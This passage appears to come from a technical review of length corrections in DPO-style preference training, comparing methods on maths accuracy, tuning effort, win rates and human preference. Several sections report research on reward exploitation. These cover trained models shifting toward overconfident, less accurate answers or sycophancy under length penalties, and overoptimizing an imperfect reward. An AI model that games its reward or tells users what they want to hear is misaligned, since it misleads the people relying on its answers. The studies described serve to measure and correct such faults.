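| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 18.1% | 22.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 37.0% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 43.9% | 50.7% |
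| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 68.7% | 54.5% | 53.0% | 55.7% |

Accuracy fell in every case, by as much as 25 points, and neither correction prevented the loss. R-DPO scored below DPO in four of the five rows, as we would expect if the penalty discourages models from writing out their steps. But SimPO lost more than R-DPO on Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Base, where its chat answers were longer than DPO's, so a model can lose accuracy without becoming terse.

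The drop is specific to maths. Over six benchmarks, including GSM8K and tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, SimPO's average was within 0.7 points of DPO's in all four original set-ups, and R-DPO's was within 1.5 points.

Meng and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the losses in maths, including the training data, the settings, and a mismatch between the chat format used in training and the test's format. They also point to likelihood displacement, which could be especially harmful in maths, where the rejected solution may differ from the chosen one by a single wrong digit.

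Adding an SFT loss directly counters displacement, because it trains the model to imitate the chosen response as well as to prefer it. With ArmoRM labels, adding this term to SimPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering about two-thirds of the earlier drop in accuracy. But it also lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4% and the raw win rate from 47.5% to 36.5%.

Lowering the learning rate may be a better compromise. After users reported that the released SimPO model had become worse at maths and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct again at lower rates. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on a different version of GSM8K with no worked examples in the prompt.

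| Learning rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4e-7 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5e-7 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 1e-6 (released model) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Halving the learning rate from 1e-6 to 5e-7 recovered nearly all the lost accuracy and kept a gain of almost 19 points in the length-controlled win rate. That win rate is higher than SimPO's with the SFT loss.

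Meng and colleagues chose a learning rate separately for each method, apparently based on chat benchmark results. A gap of a few points between methods on GSM8K may therefore reflect their different learning rates rather than whether the loss corrects for length.

Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-it showed no such trade-off. Its accuracy on the same version of GSM8K was 87.4% before training, 88.5% after DPO, and between 87.4% and 88.3% after SimPO at three learning rates. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 72.4%, compared with 67.8% for DPO, while their Arena-Hard scores were nearly equal (59.1% and 58.9%). Meng and colleagues do not know why the Llama and Gemma models behave so differently.

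### Training on maths pairs

The preference pairs in those experiments came from general chat prompts. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of step-by-step maths solutions instead. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on worked solutions, then applied eight preference methods to about 53,000 pairs. The table compares DPO's average across six maths tests with those of SimPO and ORPO, the two methods discussed earlier that average log-probabilities over tokens. For ORPO, the team removed the imitation term and added a β.

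| Model and test | After SFT | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, average | 22.2% | 30.2% | 28.9% | 29.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 83.0% | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| 14B, average | 24.0% | 32.8% | 31.5% | 32.8% |
| 14B, GSM8K | 71.6% | 87.3% | 85.9% | 86.9% |

With suitable data, every method improved accuracy, and DPO raised GSM8K accuracy by about 16 points for both models. Preference training therefore does not inevitably cause the losses seen in the 2024 experiments.

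Length averaging gave no advantage here. SimPO's average score across the six tests was about 1.3 points below DPO's on both models, which is more than the variation between random seeds. On the 14B model, about 70% of that gap came from one test. ORPO, which also averages over length, came within half a point of DPO on the 7B model and matched it on the 14B model, so averaging alone probably does not explain SimPO's lower scores.

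SimPO might also have done better with a larger β. Its best value for both models was 20, the highest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested.

### How much depends on tuning?

Meng and colleagues' 2024 search for DPO's settings had a similar limit at the other end, since they tried no β below 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues went down to 0.001 and found that DPO worked best at 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B. Both teams fine-tuned their models on UltraChat, a collection of conversations, and then used UltraFeedback for preference training.

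With the wider search, SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard was 2.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 7.5 points on Llama-3-Base in 2024. SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO 19.0%, and their confidence intervals overlap. DPO may therefore have been undertuned in 2024. But the model version and other training settings also changed, and Gorbatovski and colleagues searched less thoroughly for SimPO on this model. They tried three learning rates for DPO but only one for SimPO, and kept SimPO's γ at half of β.

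Lower values of β may also have made DPO's answers longer, which could account for some of its improvement on Arena-Hard.

In their introduction, Gorbatovski and colleagues describe all the methods as similar to DPO or worse after tuning. This slightly understates how well the averaged methods did. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO and ORPO had the two highest Arena-Hard scores, at 21.5% and 20.9%. DPO scored 19.0%, and IPO, a related method that sums log-ratios and uses a squared error, scored 19.1%. On Mistral 7B, SimPO again had the highest Arena-Hard score, but IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate.

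Whether the loss compares the scores of the chosen and rejected responses mattered more. All four of these methods make that comparison. The other four raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately, and they did worse on Llama 3.1 8B, with Arena-Hard scores of 13.5 to 17.3%. ASFT, the only one of those that averages over tokens, came last. Averaging therefore went with higher Arena-Hard scores in the first group and a lower one in the second. Because the methods also differ in other ways, the experiment does not isolate the effect of averaging.

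On an easier task, the differences almost disappeared. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the TL;DR summaries and had GPT-4o compare 500 of its summaries with reference summaries. DPO won 91.2% of comparisons, SimPO 91.6% and ORPO 90.2%, compared with 35.6% for the SFT model. With 500 comparisons, each of the three scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

Tuning one setting can raise the length-controlled win rate more than switching methods. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned ORPO's β instead of leaving it at 1, its length-controlled win rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose by 3.5 points, more than R-DPO gained over DPO in any of Meng and colleagues' set-ups.

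Methods with more settings also have more chances to get a lucky result. The ranges that Meng and colleagues list give 12 combinations of β and learning rate for DPO, but 48 combinations of settings for R-DPO and 48 for SimPO. If every combination were equally good and scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the best of 48 runs would beat the best of 12 by about 0.7 points on average. R-DPO's average gain in the length-controlled win rate was also about 0.7 points. This calculation is rough, because the team used the same prompts throughout and may not have run every combination, but it suggests that the larger search could account for all of R-DPO's gain but not all of SimPO's, which averaged 5 points.

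### What can a developer with a small budget expect?

Ahrabian and colleagues studied this problem in experiments on Phi-3 Medium that took about 86,000 GPU hours. Because few developers can afford a search of that size, the study examined each method's performance across many settings as well as its best result.

The best runs of DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed similarly. Answers from DPO's best run beat the SFT model's about 61% of the time, compared with 62% for LN-DPO and 64% for SimPO. In a direct comparison of the best runs, SimPO's answer scored higher than DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and lower on 47.5%. Between runs at each method's 75th percentile, DPO won only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO.

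The reduction in length was less dependable. It was smaller when the settings were not the best ones, although SimPO still produced the shortest answers overall. A developer who tries only a few settings may therefore get a better model by averaging over tokens, but cannot count on the full reduction in length.

SimPO had an advantage in this search too, because Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of β and γ for it, but only 6 values of β for LN-DPO and 5 for DPO, with the same choices of learning rate and number of epochs for all three. The larger search could have helped SimPO's best run, but it does not explain why its typical runs were also better.

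The scoring has biases that work in opposite directions. If the reward model favoured longer text, as many do, the shorter answers from SimPO and LN-DPO had to be better to score as well. But an answer cut off at the 256-token limit probably scores badly, which would lower the scores of whichever method hit the limit most often. The training data also concerned safety, where a short refusal is often the right answer.

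### What do people prefer?

Meng and colleagues tested their SimPO-trained Gemma model with real users by submitting it to Chatbot Arena. It ranked 25th, while the original Gemma-2-9B-it ranked 36th. In mid-September 2024, it was the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The votes confirm that users preferred the model after preference training, but they don't show that correcting for length helped. Meng and colleagues did not report a ranking for the DPO version, which had nearly the same Arena-Hard score and might have ranked as high. The SimPO model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were also 17% longer than the original model's (1,833 characters against 1,571), and Arena users tend to favour longer answers.

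Lu and colleagues' human evaluation of SamPO, described earlier, is more informative about the correction itself because it compared SamPO directly with DPO. Annotators accepted more of SamPO's answers than of DPO's, but we do not know whether SamPO also made the answers shorter, because we do not have their lengths.

It can be hard to say whether the longer of two answers is better, even when reading both. Meng and colleagues compare two answers to a question about what language people speak in Argentina. The answer from Llama-3-Base trained with SimPO is one sentence, which gives the official language as Spanish, specifically Argentine Spanish, and describes it as similar to the Spanish of neighbouring countries. The answer from Llama-3-Instruct trained with SimPO includes the dialect's name, Rioplatense Spanish, and a numbered list on its pronouns, slang and pronunciation. Meng and colleagues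 consider the second answer better because it is more detailed and better formatted.

A student of Spanish might agree, but the first answer already gives everything the question asked for. The longer one also wrongly links the "sh" sound of Argentine Spanish to the letters "c" and "z", when it belongs to "ll" and "y". A judge that rewards detail without checking it would miss this error.

In another example, the DPO and SimPO models' answers differ mostly in arrangement. Asked how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation or just being polite, the DPO model lists six signs, such as asking follow-up questions and leaning in. The SimPO model mentions many of the same signs but groups them under three headings. Meng and colleagues find this version easier to read, and many people would probably agree.

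A more direct human test would ask annotators to compare answers from DPO and a corrected method, with both methods tuned with equal effort. Researchers could report the results separately for pairs of similar length, to see whether the content had improved, and for pairs in which the corrected answer is much shorter, to see whether readers missed what the model left out.

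## Does correcting length push models into other faults?

Lamparth and colleagues argue that if length is correlated with other superficial traits, penalizing length can lead training to exploit those traits instead. They call this reward bias substitution, and their main example is confidence. A model can shorten its answers by dropping phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". If the reward model also scores direct statements higher, nothing in training discourages the model from sounding certain when it is wrong.

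Reward models do seem to favor answers without hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, all five reward models tested scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer with a hedge in front of it. When the correct answer carried the hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The two papers share authors, so they don't independently support each other.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, may also be tied to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged these people to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could favour them. But when the models gave only a binary verdict, the link with length was not reliable.

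### What can a correction do?

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the ideal policy with and without it, to see whether true quality or the average level of any other superficial trait changed. A trait is superficial if it makes no difference to quality when the other measured traits are held fixed.

| True quality | Other superficial traits stay the same | Another superficial trait changes |
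|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A length correction can overcorrect because it is too strong, in which case a weaker one would help. It can also overcorrect because length carried real information about quality, in which case a weaker correction may only do less harm. The result can also depend on which responses a developer uses to estimate the correction.

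*One Bias After Another* describes what looks like overcorrection in reward models. It paired an incorrect answer to a school maths problem with a correct answer of about 170 words, then with a padded version of the correct answer of about 480 words. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. If such a model labels preference pairs for DPO, some labels will favour an incorrect answer because it is more concise than the correct one.

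### Why can't a fixed test set tell these outcomes apart?

Developers often test reward models on a fixed collection of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a collection can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response is known.

The idea is to keep the test set the same and vary the starting model. Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters. The correction removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three traits are uncorrelated, but in the starting model's answers they may not be. If the traits are normally distributed, rewarding length shifts the average of each trait by its covariance with length, divided by β. Removing that reward reverses the shift. With β = 1, the proof's four starting models give these results (the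 0.1 stands for any small positive number):

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set, reward model and correction are identical in every row, so every test score is identical too.

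In the row for harmful substitution, confidence falls, so the model exploits both traits less than before. The word "substitution" suggests that one trait would rise as the other fell. The definition counts a change in either direction, so a length penalty that also made a model less sycophantic could not count as a clean success. The proof still holds, because changing the covariance from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise.

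The proof also requires the test responses to differ from what the starting model writes. If the starting model wrote them and β is known, a developer can weight each response by exp(reward/β), once with the correction and once without, to estimate both policies' averages. This works badly when the trained policy favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

The proof does not cover most tests of DPO variants. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use fixed prompts but judge new answers from the trained model, so they can give some indication of whether quality rose. They do not report changes in confidence or sycophancy, so they cannot distinguish a clean improvement from one contaminated by these faults.

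A second theorem shows that comparing the answers of the two trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions and assumes that researchers can measure true quality and have listed every relevant trait. In practice, they have to rely on judges or tasks with known answers.

The two kinds of test also give different results in practice. The length correction described earlier nearly eliminated the overall correlation between reward and length. But when Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected rewards to pick the best of several answers, the length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case.

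### The reinforcement learning experiment

To see whether substitution happens during training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). This reinforcement learning method samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. An explicit reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored the answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and the policy received

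reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

The training runs used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value and 600 steps per run. At λ = 8, a nine-token hedge lowers the score by 0.72 points, in addition to any deduction the reward model makes for it.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
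| How well confidence separates right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

AUROC is the probability that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. The penalty did not change accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. It also did not significantly change the measure of sycophancy, even though sycophancy was linked with length in the Reddit responses.

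Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes, at least for this model and reward model.

It is less clear why accuracy fell. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the drop to training pressure moving from length to confidence, but confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. Writing less may instead give the model less room to recall related facts before answering. That would reduce accuracy on free-form questions but not on multiple-choice ones, which matches the results. Under either explanation, the result counts as harmful substitution by their definitions, because confidence changed and accuracy fell. Researchers could test the confidence explanation by also correcting the reward model's preference for confident answers. If accuracy still fell, the shift towards confidence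 would not be the main cause.

### Does the result carry over to DPO?

The experiment used GRPO and an explicit reward model, so it does not show that substitution happens in DPO. An appendix extends the theory to DPO by treating the policy's implicit reward as the reward model. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so if a developer subtracted a length term from that reward and optimized the result, the same classification and proof would apply.

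DPO's length corrections work differently, because R-DPO, SamPO and SimPO change the loss and train a new policy. R-DPO is the closest, since its ideal policy maximizes DPO's implicit reward minus α|y|, the same kind of penalty as in the GRPO experiment, but real training on a fixed set of pairs may end far from that ideal. Researchers can still compare the answers of policies trained with and without SamPO's correction, but the correction does not correspond to a simple operation on the implicit reward that they could analyse. The theory also requires the implicit reward to be bounded, and because SimPO has no reference model, nothing guarantees that its implicit reward relative to any fixed model stays bounded.

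The appendix therefore gives researchers a way to classify what a DPO correction did. It leaves open how often substitution occurs.

R-DPO could plausibly push a model towards another fault by changing the weights on preference pairs. Suppose every pair has a length gap of 100 tokens, and the shorter response wins half the time. The more confident response wins 70% of the pairs in which the shorter one wins, and 40% of the others. In DPO, all pairs start with equal weight, so the pairs won by the more confident response have 55% of the total. With α = 0.01, R-DPO gives an initial weight of 0.73 to pairs in which the shorter response wins and 0.27 to the others, which raises that share to 62%. These numbers are invented, but developers could calculate the real shift for confidence, formatting or any other trait before training.

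### What did 30 papers measure?

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the reviewers' own retesting. Another 12 reported that corrected training or selection produced better answers, but did not report how other traits changed, which the review required for a clean success. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the answers produced.

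The five include Park and colleagues' paper on R-DPO, whose small losses in win rate at equal β were not statistically significant, so inclusion in this group does not necessarily mean that a correction clearly failed.

For DPO, the appendix lists R-DPO, SamPO, SimPO and LMPO (a 2025 method that, like SimPO, has no reference model), but not LD-DPO, LN-DPO or POET. None of the reviewed works measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, the trait that changed in the GRPO experiment.

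A paper can fail to meet this standard even if its correction works. A fault that remains after a correction may have been there before it. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Miao and others as an earlier case of substitution, because other forms of reward exploitation remained after a length penalty. By their account, Miao and others attributed this to the penalty not covering every form of exploitation. To distinguish a leftover fault from a new one, researchers need to measure it with and without the penalty.

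### Does length-penalized DPO still get worse with more training?

Even without a new bias, a policy can get worse by following an imperfect reward too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this problem in RLHF. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled the data for a second reward model. They then measured how the gold score changed as the policy optimized the second model's score. The relationship they found for reinforcement learning has the form

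gold score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √(KL divergence)

With positive a and b, the score rises until d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and two related methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When β was low, most runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. The formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

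Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with Park and colleagues' length penalty, and its win rate still fell at high KL divergence. They conclude that the penalty does not relieve overoptimization and "might even exacerbate it". The penalized model did better after an adjustment for length, but it did worse than ordinary DPO in the "lower KL constraint region", apparently the runs with a weak constraint and a large KL divergence.

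This comparison is somewhat unfair to the penalized model, because GPT-4 prefers longer summaries and because, at equal KL divergence, a model with shorter answers has changed more per token. Neither problem explains why the penalized model's win rate fell as its KL divergence grew. That fall shows that controlling length does not prevent overoptimization. The experiment did not measure other superficial traits, so it does not show whether the model had switched to one.

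The 1-billion-parameter model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to this early decline. Length also explained more of the variance in implicit reward for the smallest model, and for all sizes when the KL divergence was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to change, relies more on simple features such as length. By the KL argument given earlier for the correlation between reward and length, length should instead explain more as the policy drifts further. Some of the correlation in these runs may therefore reflect a learned preference for length.

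Rafailov and colleagues attribute overoptimization to the fact that many different policies can minimize the DPO loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain only two labels, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The policy could give them 50% each, or it could give them 1% each and put 98% on the third response, which no annotator has seen.

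A length penalty shifts the balance between A and B towards the shorter one, but the third response can still have almost any probability. In a real language model, responses share parameters, so training on A and B also affects the third, but the loss does not control how. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network with DPO on a single preference pair, both sequences in the pair became less likely, and substantial probability moved to sequences outside the data.
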